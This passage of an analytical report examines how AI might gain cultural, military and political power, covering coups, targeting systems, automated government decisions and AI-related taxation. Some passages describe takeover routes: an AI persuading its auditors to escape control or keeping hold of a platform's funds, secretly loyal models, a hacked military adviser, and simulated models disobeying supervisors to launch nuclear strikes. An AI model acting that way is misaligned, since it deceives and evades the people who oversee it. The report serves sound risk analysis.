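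The claim that culture comes first has much less support. Sahoo writes that recommendation algorithms have already shifted election results and eroded trust in institutions, but cites only one work for this, from 2014. And AI has entered many workplaces without any prior change in values. The software company that let AI review most of its code did so after an executive demanded twice as much output. People could start asking chatbots for moral advice because they already use them at work, in which case economic change would drive cultural change.

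Sahoo proposes testing the claim with an index that would track the share of widely consumed works created mainly by people, how much of the selection people do, how often they interact with each other rather than with AI, and how diverse AI's output is. If these figures fell in a country before its workers and voters lost influence, that would support the culture-first view. Sahoo does not estimate any of these figures.

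Mann would object that ideas give people power only when an organization carries them. Sahoo's example of a cultural pattern that spread through AI is Sydney, an erratic and manipulative persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Articles about Sydney probably became training material for later models, and researchers showed that other companies' models could easily imitate it. The persona spread without an organization such as a church or party, but it gave nobody any power, as Mann would expect.

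His objection is strongest against a seizure of power that depends on a new ideology, because such a seizure requires committed followers who act together. It is weaker against gradual disempowerment, which only requires that people stop objecting, much as patriarchy lasted for millennia with little objection.

### Are AI platforms organizations in Mann's sense?

The organization behind an AI platform is a company with staff, rules and customer accounts, and ChatGPT alone has more than 800 million weekly users. A chatbot can answer each user individually at any hour, which the medieval Church could not do for its believers. But a chatbot's users are not its members, and they mostly use it alone.

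Like the Medici's supporters, these users can't easily coordinate except through the party in the middle, which here is the company. The platform is therefore badly suited to starting a movement and better suited to keeping people from organizing, because a million users with the same complaint could each get a soothing answer and never learn how many others had complained.

A company could use existing technology to give its chatbot platform much of what a political party has. The chatbot could introduce like-minded users to each other, collect donations and send agents to book halls and buses. The company's owners could then mobilize supporters as well as influence opinion. For an AI to gain this power itself, it would have to keep control of the membership list and the money when the owners tried to take them back.

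### Attention, distrust and competition

Few people ask chatbots about politics, even before an election. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting. Requests for advice on whom to vote for made up about 0.01%.

Getting attention is much less of an obstacle when the audience is small. To escape control, an AI might need to persuade only a few engineers or officials, whose jobs require them to read what it writes. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the people who audit AI systems as one such audience. Experiments on the general public are a poor guide here, because auditors have more time and reason to check what an AI tells them.

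Distrust of machines has so far been a weak defence against AI persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research finding that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. People seem to react more to a suspected motive. In the study by Velez and colleagues, users of the discreet chatbot rated it as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it, by about 0.14 points on a five-point scale. They used it just as much during the study, but they were being paid to do so. Public opposition to AI in general could make users more suspicious.

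Competition also limits what one company can achieve, because users who distrust their chatbot can try another, although switching does little good if all the popular models share the same slant. Smaller groups can build persuasive models too. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small, openly available model as persuasive as GPT-4o by having a second model pick the most convincing of at least 12 draft replies. Rival campaigns could therefore argue against each other with AI of similar quality, and some of their effects would probably cancel out. But the same technique would work for people who ignore the safeguards that large companies impose.

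### From opinions to conduct

People who change their minds do not necessarily act on their new opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured opinions and actions in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. An AI tried to persuade each participant to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In the second experiment, a short conversation with the AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

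Different strategies worked best for changing opinions and for getting signatures. Of eight strategies, giving people information about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It raised signatures by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points for a combination of all the strategies. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the additional signatures came mainly from people who already did. An AI may therefore need different methods to win converts to a new movement than to mobilize members of an existing one.

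Existing organizations are best placed to benefit. Everyone who signed gave a name and email address and agreed to hear from the group behind the petition, so a group with staff and a mailing list could contact them again after the conversation's effect had faded.

Signing a petition takes little commitment, however. Schroeder gives the fascist paramilitaries, whose members fought in the streets together, as a prime example of immanent morale. We can't tell from the petition experiments whether an AI could inspire that much commitment, or whether people would have to get it from each other.

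## How could AI gain military power?

Fascist leaders needed committed followers because people had to do the fighting, and people can run away or change sides. AI could take over part of the fighting and much of the planning. Its control over force would depend on whether it selects targets, advises commanders, manages supplies or operates weapons.

### Four military jobs

A targeting AI searches satellite images, intercepted messages and databases for targets, ranks them and may propose a weapon for each. People still decide whether to fight and still launch the missiles, but they mostly choose from the targets the system shows them, so it influences whom the army attacks. A long list also leaves them little time to consider each target.

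An AI adviser can affect larger decisions, such as whether to attack, when to retreat, or whether to believe a report that the capital has fallen. Any officer can ignore its advice, but its influence grows if most officers consult the same system, because one slanted answer then reaches all of them at once.

An AI that runs military supply allocates fuel, ammunition and spare parts. Without giving any orders, it could control which brigades can move by sending fuel to one and delaying deliveries to another. However, units keep some stocks, so they could still move for a while, and a quartermaster whose deliveries don't arrive will call to find out why.

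Operating weapons gives an AI the most direct control over force, because the AI replaces a soldier who could refuse to fire. This power is only delegated as long as commanders can recall the weapons or cut off their supplies. But whoever gives the orders gains a lot of power, because fewer people have to agree to carry them out.

### Why soldiers obey some coup leaders and desert others

The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied this kind of agreement in *Seizing Power*, a book about military coups. He interviewed participants and compiled a database of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) explains that Singh rejects two common views of coups. One is that a coup is a battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins, and the other is that it is a violent election, in which officers back the side they prefer.

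Singh sees a coup as a *coordination game*, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. Most of the Ghanaian officers he interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They wanted to protect themselves and their soldiers by joining the likely winner. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds that people on the ground can't easily tell who is winning, and that a wrong guess is extremely dangerous.

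Whether officers join a coup can depend heavily on whether they expect it to succeed. Suppose an officer loses F by joining a coup that fails and S by resisting one that succeeds. An officer who cares only about these losses should join if the probability of success is above F/(F + S). If the losses are equal, the threshold is 50%, so a rumour that raises everyone's estimate from 40% to 60% could lead a whole officer corps to join, even though nobody has changed their mind about the government.

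In the Soviet Union in August 1991, the coup leaders had much more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. But Yeltsin's side convinced the army and the public that the coup leaders were weak and losing troops. The coup leaders cancelled their attack on parliament at the last moment because they were almost certain that their soldiers would disobey.

Orbach thinks Singh underrates ideology and civilians, partly because seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. In Germany in July 1944, both sides assumed that soldiers would not follow the plotters while Hitler was alive. In Japan in February 1936, wavering generals turned against a revolt once the emperor ordered them to suppress it. Both cases can still fit Singh's theory, since each officer could also use ideology to predict what the others would probably do. Turkey's failed coup of 2016 is harder to reconcile with the theory.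 The rebels seized a major television station, but the president reached the nation through an aide's iPhone, and crowds surrounded the tanks.

### Ten commanders and seven machines

Suppose a president orders ten commanders to close parliament and needs all of them to comply. If each has an independent 20% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten comply is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If AI systems that always obey replace seven of the commanders, only three people can refuse, and the chance of full compliance rises to 0.8^3, or about 51%.

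Real refusals depend on one another, because each commander is guessing what the others will do. Suppose the order looks likely to succeed three times out of four, and each commander then has only a 2% chance of refusing. In the remaining cases it looks likely to fail, and each has a 74% chance of refusing. The average chance of refusal is still 20%, but all ten commanders now comply about 61% of the time.

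| Assumption about refusals | Ten people | Three people and seven obedient systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 11% | 51% |
| Dependent on shared expectations | 61% | 71% |
| Dependent, and the obedient systems make success look likely in 95% of cases | Not applicable | 90% |

Judging by these invented numbers, the independent version seems to overstate both how well ten people protect a parliament and the direct effect of replacing seven of them. The indirect effect could be large, because the three remaining commanders would see seven units already moving and have good reason to think that resistance is hopeless.

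A coup may not need all ten units. A few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. In that case, seven obedient systems might succeed whatever the three people did.

If the seven systems instead ran one model that rejected unlawful orders 99% of the time, they would nearly always refuse together. The chance of full compliance would then fall to about 0.5%, assuming human refusals are independent. Automation could therefore make a coup much harder or much easier, depending on whom the systems obey and which orders they reject.

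### Three risk factors for an AI-enabled coup

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three developments that could let a few people, or even one, seize power in an established democracy.

*Loyalty to a few leaders* means that AI systems openly put one person's orders first. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a powerful rival hurries to buy robot soldiers. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first. This could happen without a plot, because a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and has a respectable reason to demand obedience.

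*Secret loyalties* are harder to see. A company's chief executive could tell its research AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would pass this loyalty on to its successors, and some of them would eventually end up in military equipment. Researchers have trained models that hide a goal until they can act on it. But in 2025 such deception was basic and easy to discover. Inserting it also took a lot of technical work, so a conspirator would have struggled to hide the work from colleagues.

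*Exclusive access* means a few people can use far more capable AI than anyone else. Developers already use models internally for months before releasing them. Executives or officials might keep the best systems to themselves, citing security, and use them to plan a coup, design weapons or hack into military systems. Hacking would be most dangerous if many weapons ran the same software, since a single weakness could affect most of them. Access to automated factories might also let someone secretly build a private army, which today would take too many workers to hide.

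In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers in an army rely on the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it to tell them all at once that a coup already has broad support. In Singh's terms, this works like a radio broadcast, but it comes from a trusted source and reaches every officer personally. This kind of coup needs no armed robots and could become possible earlier than one that does, although officers with phones could check the story with one another, as people did in Turkey.

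| Danger | Forethought's main safeguards | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loyalty to a few leaders | Train AI to follow the law; divide control so that nobody directs enough military AI for a coup | In a constitutional crisis, authorities may disagree about what is legal |
| Secret loyalties | Develop military AI with several independent suppliers; let auditors examine models, training data and code | Auditors may have weaker AI than the developer they are checking |
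| Exclusive access | Share capabilities with oversight bodies and several branches of government; log and review internal use | Some capabilities are too dangerous to share widely |
| Hacking | Use advanced AI to strengthen critical systems before deploying AI weapons widely | Defensive and offensive work can look alike |
| Secret weapons building | Require government oversight of AI weapons research | A small group of officials could itself be the problem |

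Forethought concedes that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Some are harder to remove, because a government can't rewrite a supplier's contract alone and other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. The safeguards may also deter many potential plotters who would act only if they saw an easy opportunity.

A more basic conflict is over whether AI weapons should always obey. People who mainly fear a small group seizing power would not want this, because stopping a coup sometimes requires a weapon to refuse an officer who insists that an order is legal. But the ability to refuse gives the AI a veto over the use of force, which is why someone more worried about an AI takeover would want the weapon always to obey. Requiring several officers to approve an order avoids part of this conflict, because people keep the veto.

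All three risk factors require AI far more capable than the AI of April 2025. AI has since become much better at programming and research, but no army has robots that could replace its infantry.

### Maven and the Minab school

AI already helps select military targets on a large scale. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) describes its role in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. The Maven Smart System, which runs on Palantir software, combines intelligence with command-and-control tools. With its help, the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in about a month.

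Besides Maven, the US government used xAI's Grok to enable strikes on Iran, according to *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026). The article reports that the government, in a lawsuit in which it backed Elon Musk over one of his data centres, acknowledged using Grok for the strikes.

Neither system gained power of its own, because people started the war and could have stopped using the software. But Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to check whether a proposed target was legitimate.

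On the first day, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media have said 168 people died. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarizes what officials told Bloomberg about an unreleased Pentagon investigation. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and American databases still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard site. For years, satellite images had shown dividing walls, separate entrances and a playground. Some analysts had noticed, but the correction never reached the main targeting database.

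The officials blamed outdated intelligence, the wrong classification, hurried targeting and heavy reliance on AI. Accounts differ over which mattered most. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) puts AI in its headline but also reports cuts to the staff who worked on preventing civilian harm. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

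The Pentagon had still not published its findings by late November. It had also delayed a separate intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. A UN fact-finding mission has found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The finding covers the attack in Minab and another on a sports complex and residential area in Lamerd. The two attacks killed at least 178 civilians, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026).

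A human team working from the same database might have chosen the same building. Overwhelmed people have made similar mistakes without AI. In 1988, for example, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up such errors.

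Minab also shows a weakness in human approval. A person adds little protection by checking an AI's target against the same record that misled the AI. The analysts who knew about the playground could have provided an independent check, but their knowledge did not reach the people who needed it.

### Autonomous weapons and the rules on human control

Weapons that fire without a person approving each shot are decades old. The Phalanx gun, which American warships have carried since about 1980, can detect and shoot at incoming missiles automatically. Israel's Harpy drone circles over an area and dives at radar transmitters. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that keep homing on a target after jamming cuts the link to the operator, who has usually already picked the target. These weapons choose when or where to strike within narrow limits, and none of them could replace a soldier patrolling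 a street.

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets, whatever weapon they use. Rules about autonomy are looser. A 2023 Pentagon directive called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't require a person to approve every shot. That year, the UN secretary-general called for a treaty by 2026 to ban weapons that work without human control. But Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, think formal limits may have to wait, because countries are still working out what they want from military AI. They see more immediate promise in confidence-building measures, in which rivals share more about what they are developing.

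Limits on military AI would be hard to verify. Inspectors enforcing a 1987 missile treaty measured neutrons from warheads to tell banned Soviet SS-20 missiles from permitted SS-25s, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable test for AI. A drone that waits for human approval and one that doesn't may differ only in their software, which the owner can change after the inspectors leave.

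The principle is clearer for nuclear weapons. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use them. But this principle barely covers what happens before the decision. The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for connecting its forces includes nuclear command and communications, and under that strategy AI helps interpret incoming information. A president with a few minutes to respond to a warning could keep the sole right to launch and still depend on an AI's judgment that an attack is under way.

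Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations in which language models played military or foreign-policy leaders. All five models in a 2024 study tended to escalate conflicts, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. These models are now old, and nothing real was at stake, so we can't infer from the results how often today's systems would do this. The results are still a good reason to test any model that might advise a nuclear commander.

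New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, so any new agreement on AI and nuclear command would have to be negotiated without it.

### Does competition push people out?

Military competition could cause gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose control step by step without anyone deciding to give it up. Suppose one country's drones can fire ten seconds after they spot a missile launcher, while its rival's operators take two minutes to approve a strike. The rival first stops requiring approval to shoot down incoming missiles. After losing some battles, it stops requiring approval for strikes on launchers, and later for strikes on any military target inside a marked zone. Each change saves some of the rival's soldiers, but by the end people approve only zones, not individual targets.

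*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) attributes the pressure to adopt military AI to the lack of any authority above states, which leaves each state responsible for its own security. It describes AI-enabled weapons as increasingly essential to military strength, and lists human control over AI-assisted command among the problems with no purely technical solution. Forethought expects the pressure to grow once AI speeds up weapons research, and worries that leaders will dismiss the risk of a coup as speculative.

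One reply is that armies also value control, because a weapon that ignores orders or hits its own side is of little use. Forethought accepts that militaries will be cautious, but doubts they would stay cautious in a war. Even a weapon that commanders find perfectly reliable can give too few people too much power.

Another reply is that speed alone does not win wars. By July 2026, the American commander in the region had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Yet Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in late November. This fits Mann's point that an army can punish people over a much larger area than it can control. But Feldstein thinks leaders confused speed with victory, and leaders who make that mistake will keep buying faster systems.

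Competition is a good reason to automate when seconds matter, as in missile defence, but not to let one person send armed machines into the country's own capital. A government could require several officers to approve any domestic use of such machines without much reducing its ability to fight a war abroad.

### What AI would still need

Militaries can run out of munitions, because striking 13,000 targets takes thousands of bombs and missiles, which factories need months or years to replace. An AI that finds targets faster makes this shortage worse. The shortage would matter less in a coup, where a few hundred armed drones might be enough to hold government buildings for a day.

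Holding them for a month would require maintenance. Small battery-powered drones typically fly for less than an hour, and somebody has to recharge, rearm and repair them. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 with mass production. But robots would need to be far more capable to do a mechanic's job. Until then, mechanics and ammunition handlers can refuse as effectively as pilots if they act before the machines leave the depot.

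A radio link lets a drone's owners call it back, but an enemy can jam the link. An autonomous drone that works without one resists jamming, but its owners may be unable to recall it. Russia and Ukraine have avoided jamming by steering some drones through long fibre-optic cables, which keep a person in control but limit the drone's range. An AI that had escaped human control would depend on vulnerable links to control some weapons, and would struggle to coordinate those that work alone.

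Rival forces are the last obstacle. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a nation with sole control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) might overwhelm its rivals as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. However, Cortés needed local allies to do this.

They also expect rival states to sabotage any project that threatened to give one country such dominance, by cyberattack or by bombing data centres. The rivals would have to discover the project in time and risk a war over it. Sabotage offers less protection against a coup, which could be over before a foreign government had decided what to do.

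Within a country, human soldiers and police would outnumber any robot force for years. But a small group could prevail without defeating them all if it convinced most of them that nobody else would fight.

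## How could AI gain political power?

A group that seized a capital with armed drones would still have to collect taxes, pay pensions and issue permits. Officials do this work, and those who object can do it slowly, badly or not at all. AI could replace many of them without a coup. It could advise the people who decide, decide individual cases, or draft and apply rules. In all three roles, a person can remain the legal decision-maker long after they have stopped making the decision.

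| Route | Who has legal authority | Where the decision may be made in practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice | The minister, legislator or judge who receives it | In the facts and options that the AI presents |
| Individual cases | The agency, or the official whose name is on the letter | In the software, unless somebody appeals |
| Rules | A legislature, or an agency that the law authorizes | In the first draft, if nobody has time to rewrite it |

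### Advice to people who decide

An AI adviser has more influence when officials have no other way to learn the facts. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion, but he can ignore their answers or have his staff check them. Officials could come to depend more on Consult, a tool the British government built to sort the public's responses to policy proposals into themes. In a 2025 trial on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, Consult found nearly the same themes as officials did. Officials could check its results because they had also read the responses. If they stop reading them, ministers will learn of the public's objections only through the tool.

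The law firm McCarthy Tétrault describes an Albanian plan to give 83 members of parliament an AI assistant each by the end of 2026. The assistants would transcribe sessions, brief members on what they missed and suggest responses during debates. Prime Minister Edi Rama's Socialist Party won 83 of the 140 seats in 2025. If one system serves a whole governing majority, whoever configures it could influence how that majority argues, although the members would still cast their own votes.

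Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, expects entire governments to lose the ability to question AI systems' recommendations. Elections continue and representatives approve what the systems recommend, but institutions come to treat human judgment as a slow and expensive step, so the experts who could have challenged the recommendations leave. In Sahoo's simulation, the loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if people have formal ways to contest decisions. These figures follow from the equations Sahoo chose, and the paper contains no data from real governments. The mechanism is still plausible, because officials who only approve analyses get little practice writing them.

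### Automated benefit decisions

Mann pointed out in 1984 that officials' secret decisions reach into everyday life, such as when they find someone ineligible for a benefit or even citizenship. Governments have automated many such decisions. The best-documented cases involve software much simpler than today's AI, so we can learn more from them about who is in charge of an automated decision than about how accurate AI would be.

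Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a scheme known as Robodebt to find people who had received too much in benefits. The scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records and often spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. A student who earned A$13,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for the other six, would appear to have earned A$500 in every fortnight, including those spent on benefits. The government demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people, who had to prove that they did not owe it.

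The government had no legal basis for calculating debts this way. Members of an administrative tribunal said so in individual cases from 2017, but the department did not appeal, so no court ruled on the method. The government conceded this only in November 2019, when a claimant took it to the Federal Court. The department had kept its legal authority throughout, but for most people the result of the averaging formula was final.

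Automated government decisions can often be wrong even when a person is involved. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a computer system to accuse tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud. When the state later reviewed these decisions, it found that 85% of about 40,000 accusations made by the computer alone were wrong, as were 44% of about 22,600 in which a person had played some part. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but an official's participation clearly did not guarantee that anyone had examined the evidence.

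Modern AI could probably do much better than Robodebt, and perhaps better than overworked officials. That would be good for claimants, but it would also make the AI harder to remove. Robodebt ended because it was wrong so often that its victims could find lawyers, journalists and each other. Few people would organize against a system that was right 99% of the time, even if nobody could explain its errors or change how it worked.

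### Drafting and applying rules

In 2023 a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT to draft an ordinance that would stop the city charging residents for stolen water meters. The council passed it unanimously before he revealed that ChatGPT had written it. The council had full legal authority and could have rejected the draft, but its members did not know that an AI had written it, which was an unusual reason to read it carefully.

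The US government has tried this on a larger scale. In July 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting office set up by President Trump, wanted to use an AI tool to select about 100,000 federal rules for repeal. The tool had produced decisions on more than 1,000 sections of regulations at the housing department in under two weeks, though an employee said it had misread the law in several places. In January 2026 ProPublica, an investigative news outlet, reported that the transportation department planned to have Google's Gemini write draft regulations and had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule.

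An American agency must usually publish a proposed rule, consider the public's comments and explain its choice, and a court can strike down a rule that the agency hasn't adequately explained. This process is close to what Mann means by routine negotiation with groups in society. AI could let an agency complete every step without its officials negotiating with anyone. One system could draft the rule, and another could summarize the comments, many of them written by companies' own AI. The first system could then write the agency's reply, and an official would sign the result.

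The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that AI would help write and amend its laws, which it expected to make lawmaking 70% faster. Its rulers already decide most matters without an elected legislature that could stop them, so AI would save them time. In a democracy, it might also let a government avoid some debate.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania has gone furthest in giving an AI a political title. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people obtain documents from a government website. The Albanian government says it had registered 972,000 interactions by September, the month Prime Minister Edi Rama named it a minister. Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) describes its main responsibility as overseeing public tenders and assessing each bid objectively. Rama promised that this would make tenders completely free of corruption.

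Diella's appointment changed very little legally. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent adult citizens, and the presidential decree on the new government made Rama responsible for Diella, according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). Parliament approved the cabinet's programme with 82 votes while the opposition boycotted, Fortune (2025) reports.

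Diella does not seem to have gained any power in practice either. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) describes it as still a chatbot and quotes an IT expert who knew of no public evidence that it made decisions on its own. By August 2026 the government still had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, according to *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (IntelliNews, 2026).

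Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. Those tenders did not cover Diella's development, and nobody had been indicted as of August. The scandal still overshadowed Diella's first anniversary in September, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

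Bribery is still possible when an AI makes decisions, because people control its data and instructions. If Diella ever scores bids, a corrupt official might need to change only one setting instead of winning over a committee. The government says it will make Diella's decisions auditable, which could expose such a change if the auditors are independent. A Facebook user quoted in the Tirana Times article expected the stealing to continue and Diella to get the blame, which is a risk whenever a government presents a decision as the machine's.

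### Fewer officials who can refuse

A rich democracy with good records could gain far more from AI than Albania has. In Mann's table of state types, such a country is bureaucratic, with high infrastructural and low despotic power. AI could increase its infrastructural power by making it very cheap to check a tax return or inspect a permit application. It could also increase despotic power by replacing officials, whose ability to delay or refuse is one reason rulers have to negotiate. A state that gained enough of both would become authoritarian.

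Mann imagines a modern state ruled by a Red Queen who can have anyone beheaded on a whim, and warns that there would be “no hiding place” from her. But she would still need officials to look people up, freeze their accounts and send the police.

Officials sometimes refuse to carry out political orders. In September 1972, an aide to President Nixon gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the American tax agency, a list of the president's political opponents to investigate. Walters took the list to the Treasury secretary, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked it in a safe. If an AI had been selecting the tax returns to audit, the White House might have needed only one cooperative person who could edit the AI's instructions.

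But officials' discretion has also done great harm. For decades, registrars in the American South used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting, while passing white applicants whose answers were no better. Software that applied one published standard to everyone would have made this harder. Automation takes power from officials and gives it to whoever sets the standard, so its effect on democracy depends on whether anyone can hold that person to account.

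Faster permits and more accurate tax bills would show only that infrastructural power had grown. In a move towards an authoritarian state, rulers would also carry out more orders that courts later found illegal, and fewer officials would have the right to stop an AI system or even see its instructions. Under Mann's theory, there would be evidence against such a move if agencies corrected the system itself after successful appeals, and if courts, legislatures and opposition parties could use equally good AI to examine what the government was doing.

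The evidence so far shows governments gaining reach, but it doesn't show AI changing the type of state. Robodebt harmed hundreds of thousands of people in Australia, which remained a democracy. This fits Mann's remark that even democratic states are strong against individuals and weak groups. National trends will be hard to interpret because countries also become more authoritarian for reasons unrelated to AI. It would be more informative to compare agencies that automated their work with similar agencies in the same country that did not.

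### Would AI income work like oil income?

Rulers also negotiate with citizens because they need tax revenue. A government funded by oil needs taxes less, and income from AI might have the same effect. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression.

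Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. They followed countries over long periods, in some cases from 1800, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make a country less democratic. Perhaps undemocratic countries had been more likely to become dependent on oil. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments nationalized foreign oil companies and began collecting most of the profits.

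If Ross and Andersen are right, it matters who receives the income from AI. A government that owned or heavily taxed AI companies could become independent of its citizens, as oil states did. If the companies kept the money, they would gain economic power instead, and the government might come to depend on them.

Norway is the best-known exception. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it later put the revenue into a fund, of which governments are expected to spend only about 3% a year. Botswana has held regular elections while depending largely on diamond revenue. Today's democracies would also have working institutions in place before AI income arrived, which is a reason for hope. But Norway still needed its people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and a highly automated state might not.

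Oil states suggest that if governments had AI income, people could live well and still have little say. In Kuwait, where the state provides generous benefits, the emir suspended the elected parliament in 2024 for up to four years. Bales would call this disenfranchisement without incapacitation. It is a more accurate warning than the one in *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), which uses oil states to argue that governments with AI income would stop looking after their people. *Position* wrongly says that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both are high-income countries whose governments spend heavily on public jobs, health care and subsidies.

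Irwin and colleagues also quote a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of national income:

maximum labour tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α) / [1 + ε(1 − α)]

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how much taxable labour income responds to the tax. If ε is 1 and labour's share of income falls from 55% to 11%, as in the earlier example with an elasticity of substitution of 2, the maximum falls from about 35% of GDP to about 10%.

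Output in that example also grew about 25-fold, so labour taxes could still bring in roughly seven times as much money as before. Citizens could lose leverage even if the government stayed solvent, because taxpayers who refused to pay would be withholding a much smaller share of what the economy produced, and the government could tax the rest.

### A tax on tokens

Irwin and colleagues propose a *token tax*, a surcharge of, for example, 10% on what customers pay to use AI models. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and providers usually charge by the token. Because the tax is due where people use the AI, a country without its own data centres would also receive revenue.

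An AI provider could under-report its tokens, so the cloud company that runs the model would check the figures in up to three stages. It would first try to verify the count without access to the model's internal workings. If that failed, it would apply a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort it would inspect the system. Irwin and colleagues judge, without measuring, that the token tax would be easier to audit than a levy on companies that lay off workers, and less harmful to innovation than a higher corporation tax. They leave open how to tax companies that run models on their own machines, and how to stop countries with leading AI companies from blocking the tax.

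The proposed tax would apply only to final consumption, to avoid discouraging investment in AI. This leaves a large gap. If a manufacturer replaced its purchasing staff with an AI agent, it would be using the AI as a business input, so the tax apparently wouldn't apply, even though the staff had paid income tax.

A token tax could also create the dependence it is meant to prevent, because a government that collected most of its revenue from a few cloud companies would resemble one that relied on oil royalties. Taxing final consumption would help somewhat, since households need money to buy AI services. Paying part of the revenue directly to citizens, as Alaska has done with its oil fund since 1982, would help more. Voters notice when a government cuts a payment they receive every year, though this protects them only as long as their votes count.

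### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public over how much decision-making people should ever give to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Amodei had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson said that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

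Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". His colleague Dean Ball said that many people in AI safety expect one, though not all welcome it. Elon Musk has long predicted that humans will be like pet Labradors to a superintelligence, but has also backed technology to connect brains to computers so that people can keep up.

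Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He distinguishes between AI governing society and AI completing a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a drug (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He accused rivals of using slogans about human control without changing what they build. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Axios stood by its original article.

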